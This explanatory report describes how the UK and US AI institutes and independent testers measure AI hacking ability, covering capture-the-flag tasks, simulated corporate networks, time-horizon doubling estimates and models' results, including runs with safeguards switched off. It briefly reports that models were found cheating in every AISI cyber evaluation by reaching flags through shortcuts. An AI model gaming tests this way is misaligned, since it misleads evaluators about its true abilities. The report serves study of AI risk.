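# What government institutes and independent testers report about the growth of AI hacking ability

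## Who tests AI models for hacking ability, and what do they test?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read and write computer code. They can also find flaws in software, which can then be repaired or used to break in. Since 2023, two government bodies and a few specialist firms and non-profits have tested successive models on hacking problems in practice systems and published some of the results. The government bodies are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The main testers outside government are the security company Irregular and two non-profits, METR and Lyptus Research.

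Governments care about how fast AI hacking ability is growing at least as much as about any one model. AISI's post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains that the institute tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare for frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date. The institute also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for businesses.

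### What a test consists of

Most published scores come from narrow cyber tasks, which are self-contained problems that each test one skill. The model usually solves a task by finding a hidden string of characters, called the flag. In a beginner's task, a small program might ask for a password. The model has to study the program to work out which password it accepts, then submit the text that appears when the password is entered. Human security enthusiasts compete to solve the same kind of puzzle in "capture the flag" contests. Marking is simple because the flag is either right or wrong. AISI sorts its narrow tasks into four levels of difficulty.

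A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a complete, multi-step attack. A toy range might be a made-up company with a receptionist's computer, a mail server and a database, where the model starts on the first and must reach the flag in the last. Real ranges are longer. "The Last Ones", one of the two that AISI was using in May 2026, imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps. A model can be good at every step and still fail a range because it loses track of its plan or can't recover from a mistake. Both of AISI's ranges are easier than a real target because nobody defends the network and the model starts with a foothold inside it.

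A language model on its own only produces text, so a tester needs a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and act over many steps. US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) describe a simple scaffold in their joint report on OpenAI's o1 model. The software sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of everything so far. The model replies with a command, for instance to list the files in a folder. The software runs the command on an isolated machine, adds the output to the record, and sends it all back. This repeats until the model submits a flag or uses up its allowance.

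That allowance is often a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens on its narrow tasks, so a model that needs three million to find the flag fails. Some testers instead cap the number of messages, the time or the money spent. AISI points out that such caps keep tests affordable and make their results comparable.

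What a tester can learn depends partly on which version of a model it receives. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output. GPT-5.5 is a closed-weight model, which means that OpenAI keeps the weights to itself and customers reach the model through OpenAI's interfaces. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. Testers can therefore examine GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission, but they need the developer's cooperation to examine a closed-weight model before its release.

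Safeguards can also hide what a model is able to do. A chatbot asked to break into a neighbour's wireless network will probably refuse. The refusal may come from the model's training or from a system-level safeguard, such as a filter that reads the request and blocks it before the model replies. Because a task failed this way reveals little about the model's ability, testers of raw ability prefer to have the safeguards off.

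Developers also save versions of a model, called checkpoints, at several points in its development. Two checkpoints with the same name can differ a good deal. After AISI published its first results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint, which did better. The o1 that the two governments tested in 2024 was an early version that had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The governments adjusted their scaffolds to compensate and made no claims about any other version.

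### The British institute

AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. Besides hacking tests, this money pays for research on chemistry and biology, persuasion, and the chance that people lose control of AI systems. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute had tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023.

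The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, gave the institute its present name in February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, including cyberattacks, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. This probably changed little for the hacking tests, since Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same, and the institute had already published cyber results in May 2024.

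AISI can test unreleased models because developers agree to share them, and it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft that covers tests of high-risk abilities. AISI publishes its results mainly in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* and in shorter posts on single named models, such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The report pools results to show general trends and is not meant to compare particular models or companies. AISI also offers its testing software, Inspect, for free, and the American half of the o1 test used scaffolds built on it.

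### The American centre

CAISI started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In April 2024 it agreed with the UK AI Safety Institute to test models jointly and share access to them, and that August it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The two institutes published their first joint report, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024. They published their second, on OpenAI's o1, on 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI released the model. Each institute had run its own tests of o1 during a limited period before the release and had given OpenAI its initial findings before the release.

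In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still within NIST (NIST, 2025). NIST described the center as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. The Commerce Department also wanted it to look for threats in foreign AI systems (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

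Congress funds CAISI, which has less money than AISI in London. The fiscal 2026 spending agreement sets aside "up to" $10 million for NIST's AI work through CAISI, according to a summary by Federal Budget IQ. CAISI may have other resources and can borrow evaluators from elsewhere in government, so the exact gap with AISI's £60 million is hard to calculate.

CAISI's access to models widened on 5 May 2026, when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST, developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements support testing in classified settings.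 By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

Few of those have been made public. The assessments of individual models that NIST lists from after the 2025 reorganisation are of Chinese systems: several from DeepSeek, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Kimi K3, which CAISI examined with AISI. The list has no comparable series for American models.

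Documents from October 2026 refer to CAISI by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). One is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which advises developers on what to do when AI agents act outside their instructions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls the centre "recently renamed" and traces it back to the AI Safety Institute. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 among the centre's own news. The wording follows President Trump's campaign to rename AI "Super Intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) discusses in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*. Most of the centre's published test results still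 carry the name CAISI.

### Firms and non-profits

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is an Israeli company founded in 2023. Its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* reports $80 million from investors led by Sequoia and Redpoint, and millions of dollars in annual revenue. According to CTech, it has contracts with AI laboratories including OpenAI and Anthropic. These contracts give Irregular close access to the models, and some of its findings appear in the laboratories' own publications. OpenAI, for example, cites its evaluations in the system cards (the technical documents that accompany a new model) for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Irregular is therefore less independent than a government institute, though it also works with the British government. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that Irregular released its own hacking benchmark in June 2026.

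METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it does use model access and large amounts of free tokens from developers. METR is best known for the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR measures this mainly on software engineering, a broader skill than hacking, but hacking tests now use the method too.

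Lyptus Research is much smaller. Its founder, Sean Peters, a software engineer in Australia, set out to apply METR's method to hacking and raised the money on Manifund, a site for small research grants. The published study cost about $70,000, including roughly $10,000 for the ten security professionals who took part and a similar amount for using models through their developers' paid interfaces. This access let Lyptus test what a paying customer can use. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus allowed each model two million tokens, close to AISI's cap.

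These testers have many ties to one another. AISI funds METR and has studied token budgets with Irregular. AISI and Lyptus both borrowed METR's method for their own time horizons, and Joel Becker of METR funded Lyptus's early work. If the testers all report fast growth, that is still some evidence for it, since they recruited different experts and ran their own tests. But a flaw in the shared method would affect all of their time horizons.

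### When scores add up to a trend

The tests of o1 show how much a score depends on how a model is tested: o1 beat earlier models in US AISI's test, but was level with or behind the best of them in UK AISI's. US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from researchers at Stanford University, and gave each model ten attempts at every challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. o1 solved 45% of the challenges at least once, and the best earlier model solved 35%. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. At the "technical non-expert" level, o1 solved 79% of the challenges and the best earlier model solved 90%. At the next level, "cybersecurity apprentice", both solved 46%.

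Scores also depend on how attempts are counted. On Cybench, o1 scored 45% with ten tries per task but 35% when averaged over single attempts. The best earlier model scored 35% with ten tries, so comparing the two 35% figures would hide o1's improvement.

To measure growth, a tester has to give every model the same tasks, with the same budget and scoring, and should also keep the scaffold the same. On a well-known software engineering test, AISI found that the best scaffolds of late 2024 raised average success by almost 40% over a basic one. A tester who upgrades the scaffold between two models therefore can't tell how much of the gain comes from the newer model. Even a fixed scaffold is not perfectly fair, because it may suit one model better than another.

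A single high score doesn't show how quickly models are improving. If a new model solves 90% of a task set, its predecessor could have solved 20% or 89%, and the score doesn't show how many months separated the two. It may also overstate the model's ability if the tasks are public. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that built a chemistry test with CAISI, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so Scale kept its questions private.

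AISI holds its test conditions steady by capping models at 2.5 million tokens, and it says this cap understates what the newest models can do. It keeps the cap because without it these models succeed so often on the narrow tasks that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon for them.

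## How fast does the UK institute say hacking ability is growing?

AISI's main finding is that the length of hacking task the leading models can complete doubles every few months. In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two models it tested that April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above even the faster trend. These figures all come from AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks, so their meaning depends on which tasks the suite includes and how AISI converts success rates into lengths of time.

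### The tasks

The suite covers reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacks on websites, cryptography, and finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI grades each task by the experience a person would need to solve it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes the kind of person AISI has in mind for each level. The task counts below are for the 70-task version of the suite in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

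| Level | Experience needed | Typical person | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Some technical skill, little or no security knowledge | Data analyst, engineer | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | Less-skilled hacker for hire, opportunistic criminal | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | Ransomware developer, analyst in a security operations centre | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | Veteran with deep knowledge of several fields | 8 |

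The levels are matters of judgement, and AISI doesn't always define them consistently. The Trends Report defines an apprentice as someone with one to three years of experience in its glossary, but with less than one year in its list of milestones. Both definitions describe someone near the start of a security career.

The suite's size also varies between publications. The full suite had 96 tasks in July 2026, but AISI used only 70 of them when it compared models over time, because it needed tasks that the older models had also attempted. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 95 tasks for the GPT-5.5 tests, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used 71. The versions probably overlap heavily, but percentages from two AISI publications are not strictly comparable, especially at the expert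 level, which has only eight tasks, so solving one more raises a model's score by 12.5 percentage points.

Each task also has a duration, the time a security expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. In May 2026 the longest duration was 12 hours.

### Scores at each level

The simplest evidence of growth is that models' attempts succeed more often. In late 2023 the best models solved apprentice-level tasks about 9% of the time, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. That rose to just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% by December 2025. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could solve any expert-level tasks.

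The 50% is an average of the model's success rates on individual tasks. AISI normally gave each model ten attempts at every task. A model could therefore score 50% by solving half the tasks every time, or by solving every task half the time. These would be quite different abilities, since an attacker who can easily retry may not mind a model that fails half the time.

The rise of almost 40 percentage points since early 2024 is unlikely to be due to chance. AISI calculates the standard error by dividing the spread of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. If there were 25 apprentice tasks, as in the later 70-task version, the standard error on a 50% score would be at most about 10 percentage points.

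The Trends Report may understate the pace because it places each model at its original release date, even though AISI tested later checkpoints of some models from before 2025. If those checkpoints were better than the original releases, the early part of the chart is too high and the slope too shallow.

Scores at the expert level rose later and faster. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that no model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and that a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts. GPT-5.5 then did slightly better on these tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The comparison with early 2025 somewhat overstates the newer models' improvement, because AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on expert tasks, 20 times the cap it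 used to estimate time horizons. But the larger allowance can't explain the whole rise, because Mythos Preview also solved all of the suite's longest tasks under the lower cap.

Progress has been uneven across tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports in a footnote that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A company that relied on an AI model for one security job could find the next version worse at it, even if the average score had risen.

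A more basic problem with using success rates to measure growth is that they stop at 100%. Once a model solves every apprentice task, a better model can't score higher. It is also hard to compare a rise from 10% to 50% on apprentice tasks with a rise from zero to 73% on expert ones. AISI needed a single scale for models of very different ability, so it adopted one from METR.

### How AISI calculates a time horizon

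AISI measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human to complete. It records how often a model solves each task, and success usually falls as tasks get longer. AISI then fits a smooth curve to the results. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes a chosen success rate.

The usual curve is a logistic one, drawn against the logarithm of human time. It can be written in terms of the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

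odds of success = (h ÷ t)^k

Here t is the length of the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the h and k that best match the results.

Suppose a model has an h of 64 minutes and a k of 1. Its odds of success are 1 to 1 (50%) on a 64-minute task, 4 to 1 (80%) on a 16-minute task, and 1 to 4 (20%) on a task of a little over four hours. Its 50% time horizon is therefore 64 minutes, and its 80% time horizon is 16 minutes.

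The Trends Report used the 50% threshold. AISI's May 2026 post focuses on the 80% threshold, which always gives a shorter horizon and is closer to what people would call reliable. AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, which has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. AISI says this figure applies to its testing setup, with 2.5 million tokens per task, and to tasks similar to those in its suite.

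The 16 minutes is how long the tasks take an expert, not how long Sonnet 4.5 works on them. A model may take far less time than the expert, or more. The horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do everything an expert does in 16 minutes. AISI notes that models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the curve can't show that a model faces a steady risk of a fatal mistake in each minute of work, because it combines success rates on different tasks. A model may fail on eight-hour tasks because mistakes build up over many steps, or because long tasks are more likely to contain one step it can't do at all. Either would make the curve fall. The difference matters for forecasting, since better planning and memory would help with the first problem and do little for the second.

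### From horizons to a doubling time

To estimate the pace of progress, AISI takes only the models that were the most capable at the time of their release. It plots their horizons against time and fits an exponential curve, which assumes that the horizon grows by the same percentage every month. The number of months it takes to double is the doubling time. If that is D, then after m months the horizon has grown by a factor of

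2^(m ÷ D)

Horizons grow about 2.8 times in a year if they double every eight months, and about 5.9 times if they double every 4.7 months. The gap widens over time because the growth compounds. The table shows the formula's results for both of AISI's estimates and for the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months that AISI found when it checked the second one. The last column starts from a horizon of 16 minutes.

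| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | 16 minutes becomes, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 45 minutes |
| 5.0 months | 5.3 times | 28 times | 84 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times | 94 minutes |
| 4.1 months | 7.6 times | 58 times | 2 hours |

The two-year column shows what each rate implies if it continues. AISI calls its exponential curve an imperfect model of past results and does not offer it as a prediction.

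### Why the estimate fell from eight months to 4.7

AISI calls the change from eight months to 4.7 an acceleration. The two estimates differ in more than their dates, so the change may not mean that progress nearly doubled in speed over the winter of 2025–26.

The first estimate starts much earlier. In the Trends Report, AISI says models could complete tasks of less than ten minutes in early 2023 and of over an hour by mid-2025. It gives a doubling time of roughly eight months as an "upper bound", so the true doubling time might have been shorter. The February estimate counts only from late 2024, when AI companies introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before they answer. If progress was slower before then, leaving out the earlier period would shorten the estimated doubling time even if the rate of progress had not changed since.

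The estimated doubling time can depend heavily on the starting date. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found 9.8 months when it counted from 2019, but 5.7 months when it counted from 2024.

AISI also had new models to include. The Trends Report covers models released up to October 2025. McFadyen and colleagues list several later models that AISI tested on its hacking tasks, including Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November, and Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February. Strong results from these models would have steepened the curve, and that part of the change would be evidence of faster progress.

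The task durations may also have changed. The horizon chart in the Trends Report uses experts' estimates of how long tasks take, but by May AISI had timed people on more than a third of the tasks. The success threshold does not explain the difference, because AISI's November estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80%.

AISI doesn't break the change down into these parts. Its figures support the claim that horizons have grown faster since late 2024 than they did on average from 2023 to 2025, but they are much weaker evidence that the pace jumped between November and February.

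### Two models above the trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same month. Both had time horizons well above what AISI would have expected from either estimate. By July, AISI was describing the two models' results as some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing.

It is hard to say how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are, because the suite had too few tasks that were difficult for them. It had six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time with the cap, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

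To estimate a model's time horizon precisely, AISI needs to see the model fail some tasks, because the horizon is the task length at which success drops to 80%. If a model still succeeds every time at 12 hours, that drop might come at 15 hours or at 100. AISI's chart therefore has very wide upper error bars for both models.

In July AISI put the 80% horizon at the frontier at roughly two hours under the same cap, which seems far too low for models that rarely or never fail on tasks of eight hours or more. The most likely explanation is that the curve has to fit the whole suite, which has only six tasks that long, so failures on the far more numerous shorter tasks can lower the curve. The two hours may also describe the general trend line rather than the best single model. In either case, the time a task takes a human is a rough guide to how difficult it is for these models, and the two-hour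 figure does not mean they become unreliable on anything longer.

AISI said in May that it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. They came from different companies within weeks of each other, which is one reason to suspect something broader. Digital Watch reports that AISI also concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. According to The Decoder, the institute thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvement in programming and working independently. If so, other developers' models should show similar gains even if they aren't specifically trained to hack.

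Both models took the same test, however, so a quirk of the suite could have inflated both results. That is less likely because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were also the first two models to finish "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI does not use to estimate the time horizons.

### How much can the estimate bear?

AISI published several checks and caveats with its 4.7-month figure. In the most direct check, it recalculated the doubling time with each model left out in turn, because one unusual model can greatly change an exponential curve fitted to only a few points. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. These figures exclude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the fast pace does not depend on those two exceptional models.

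The range is narrower than the real uncertainty. Leaving out a model shows whether the result depends on that model, but every calculation still uses the same tasks and durations, so this check can't detect a fault that affects every model, such as wrong durations.

AISI tested its tasks differently, by recalculating each model's horizon 1,000 times with random re-draws of the tasks and attempts, then charting the spread of results. The spread shows how much a horizon depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite. This method works less well for long tasks, because the suite has only six. If all six happen to suit AI models, so will the long tasks in every re-draw. AISI acknowledges that a larger sample could include long tasks that models find harder or easier, which would lower or raise the horizons.

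The task durations are probably the weakest part of the estimate. AISI had few human timings for the six longest tasks, and different experts might have been quicker or slower than those it timed. An error that scaled every duration equally would not change the doubling time. If AISI's experts all took twice as long as typical ones, for example, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's would be the same.

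An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious. If the 15-minute tasks really take 15 minutes but the tasks listed at eight hours take only four, a model that moves from the first group to the second has doubled its horizon five times on AISI's scale but only four times in reality. If the error grew smoothly between those two lengths, a doubling time of 4.7 months would really be about 5.9 months, and growth over a year would be about fourfold instead of nearly sixfold. There is no evidence of such an error in AISI's suite, but it would be hard to detect with so few timings of long tasks. The long tasks could just as easily take more time than listed, in which case growth would be faster than reported.

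Even if the human timings were perfect, equal steps in human time might not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined this with 228 of METR's software tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, but Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

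If hacking tasks behave the same way, a small gain in ability would have moved models quickly through the range around 16 minutes, where Sonnet 4.5 was. Part of the fast growth since late 2024 would then be a product of the scale, and growth should have slowed once models passed half an hour. Instead, AISI's results from April 2026 show the largest jumps among the most capable models. The scale is therefore unlikely to explain most of the trend, although nobody appears to have run Nguyen and Fithian's test on AISI's own tasks.

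The success rates could also be wrong. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the flag by a shortcut hasn't shown the skill the task was meant to test. Any such successes that AISI missed would lengthen the estimated horizon, whereas the token cap shortens it.

None of these problems is big enough to change the conclusion that growth is fast. With the hypothetical timing error above, the doubling time is still under six months, and even the old estimate of eight months implies that horizons nearly triple each year. AISI's calculation from METR's software tests, which use different tasks, gives a doubling time of 4.2 months. The evidence is strong enough to support AISI's conclusion that task lengths have doubled "on the order of months, not years", but not to distinguish a doubling time of four months from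 one of six.

### AISI's newer estimate

AISI returned to the subject in July 2026 with a different method. It used what it calls a penalised fit to calculate time horizons at 50 million tokens as well as under the usual cap. The penalty steers the calculation away from extreme answers, so it still gives a finite horizon when a model has very few failures, but the result depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

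For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If "steeper" refers to doublings per month, a doubling time of 4.7 months at the lower budget would correspond to about 2.9 months at the higher one. This conversion is only illustrative, because the 4.7-month figure covered a longer period than the July trend. The frontier horizon at the higher budget was about 14 hours, longer than the longest task in the suite two months earlier, so it was probably extrapolated beyond the tasks themselves.

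AISI published no further posts devoted to doubling times on its blog between July and late October 2026. Its most recent statement about the pace is in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, which describes "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". The evidence comes from a simulated network rather than the narrow suite, so the post gives no new doubling time.

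## What happened when models attacked the UK institute's simulated networks?

At the start of April 2026, AISI was using two cyber ranges (simulated networks), and no model was known to have finished either. By December, models had finished both, and two OpenAI models had also broken into a third range, Zero Energy, which AISI had designed to stay difficult for some time.

### Two networks that nobody defended

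At first, AISI adapted public capture-the-flag puzzles for its hacking tests. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute started building ranges as well because the puzzles are simpler than a real attack and poorly represent the monitoring an intruder would face inside a company.

In The Last Ones, the model must steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a small company's network. It has to map the network, break into machines, steal login details, use them to move between machines, and work out how unfamiliar software operates. The attack has 32 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues group into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

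AISI counts the steps a model completes, so a model that gets halfway scores 16 instead of failing. This makes the range useful for comparing models too weak to finish it. The steps probably aren't equally hard, though, so a model that has completed 16 may still have most of the difficult work left.

The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, according to The Decoder. These systems run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. An attacker often has to get through ordinary office computers to reach them, and Cooling Tower includes a section of office computers too.

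A 20-hour attack generates far more text than a short puzzle, so AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges, 40 times the cap it uses when measuring time horizons. No model can process that much text at once, so the scaffold condenses the record of earlier work during the attack. If the condensed version leaves out a password, the model may have to find it again.

AISI's first study of the two ranges (Folkerts et al., March 2026) compared seven models, none of which finished either range. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, stopped making progress early in The Last Ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was the strongest model before Mythos Preview and completed 16 steps on average.

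AISI tested the older models less. In the chart it published in April, Opus 4.6 had ten attempts with the full 100 million tokens, while Opus 4.5 and three other models had five each. AISI stopped GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million tokens. The early stop probably made little difference to GPT-4o's result, since its progress had already levelled off, but the right-hand side of the chart, where the newest models pull ahead, therefore compares fewer models on fewer attempts.

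### The first complete attacks

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI reported in April that it completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The other seven attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6 managed. Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three complete attempts, so its average of 22 doesn't describe a typical run.

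Mythos Preview failed to finish the Cooling Tower range. It got stuck in the parts made up of ordinary computers, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in two of ten attempts according to gentic.news. In May, AISI published new figures for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, the industrial range, which it did in three of ten attempts.

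The change for Mythos Preview came from a newer checkpoint that AISI had received from Anthropic. The institute concluded that its estimate of what the best models can do may need to change even when no company has released a new model.

AISI gave no reason for the change in GPT-5.5's count. It may have tested a different version of the model. AISI writes only "GPT-5.5" in its text, but The Decoder, in describing AISI's chart, calls the model GPT-5.5-Cyber. AISI could also have run the model again or rescored one of the original attempts.

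Mythos Preview's score on the expert-level narrow tasks also changed, from 73% in AISI's April post to 68.6% when gentic.news reported GPT-5.5's score of 71.4%. GPT-5.5's score is higher than Mythos Preview's later score but lower than its earlier one.

### What ten attempts can show

With so few attempts, luck has a large effect on the counts. A model with a true success rate of 26% would finish six or more of ten attempts about once in 40 sets of ten, and a model with a true rate of 88% would finish six or fewer about as rarely. A result of six in ten is therefore compatible with any true success rate from about 26% to 88%. This is a 95% confidence interval, and the table gives one for each result on the first two simulated networks.

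| Model | Range | Finished | True success rates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

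The intervals overlap so much that the counts can't rank the models. Even the rise from three to six for Mythos Preview is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If the two checkpoints were equally good, their counts would still differ by three or more in about 26% of such comparisons. The newer checkpoint is probably better, because it also finished Cooling Tower, which the first one had failed to do, but these figures don't show that it is twice as good.

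Small samples matter much less for judging whether a model can finish a range at all, because one genuine success shows that it can. Mythos Preview succeeded three times in its first set of attempts.

Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who is free to retry. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. On AISI's first two ranges, the model faced no consequences for failing or setting off an alarm. In a real company, a clumsy first attempt might alert the security team, which could then block the second.

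After Mythos Preview's first solves, AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own once given access to the network. It would not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI also expected ranges without defences to become too easy to reveal differences between the best models, and it planned new ones with active monitoring, automated protection on each machine, and people or software responding to the attack.

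### A network with no planted way in

AISI carried out part of that plan with Zero Energy, which it made public on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security design.

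AISI deliberately left a weak route for the model to find in The Last Ones. Zero Energy's designers left no such route and tried to make the network secure, so the model has to find whatever they overlooked.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network's defences. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, so an attacker who controls one doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated computer. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and protective software on the machines looks for signs of an attack. Many real companies have some of these measures, but fewer have all of them.

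The model started on a machine that could reach the network, but it had no username or password for the network. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section and gave it no further guidance.

AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released the model.

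| Model | Completed runs solved | True success rates that fit | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of a fault in the testing infrastructure, so AISI didn't count it. A perfect record doesn't prove that a model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 74% has about a 1 in 40 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The results are still much more decisive than those from The Last Ones, because the lowest success rate consistent with GPT-6.2 Astra's record is higher than most of the rates consistent with Mythos Preview's record of six in ten.

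GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50, and much of the press coverage led with those figures. Its median run took almost three times as long and used 73.1 million tokens. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months that AISI's staff had spent, but as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, the staff were building the test rather than trying to pass it. A fair comparison would need skilled human attackers to try the same network.

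AISI must have run several attempts at once, because twelve runs of about 15 hours each can't fit one after another into four days. An attacker with the same model could do that too, and could try a dozen networks for roughly $2,000 if the costs were similar. That figure covers only the use of the model and excludes the work of setting up an attack.

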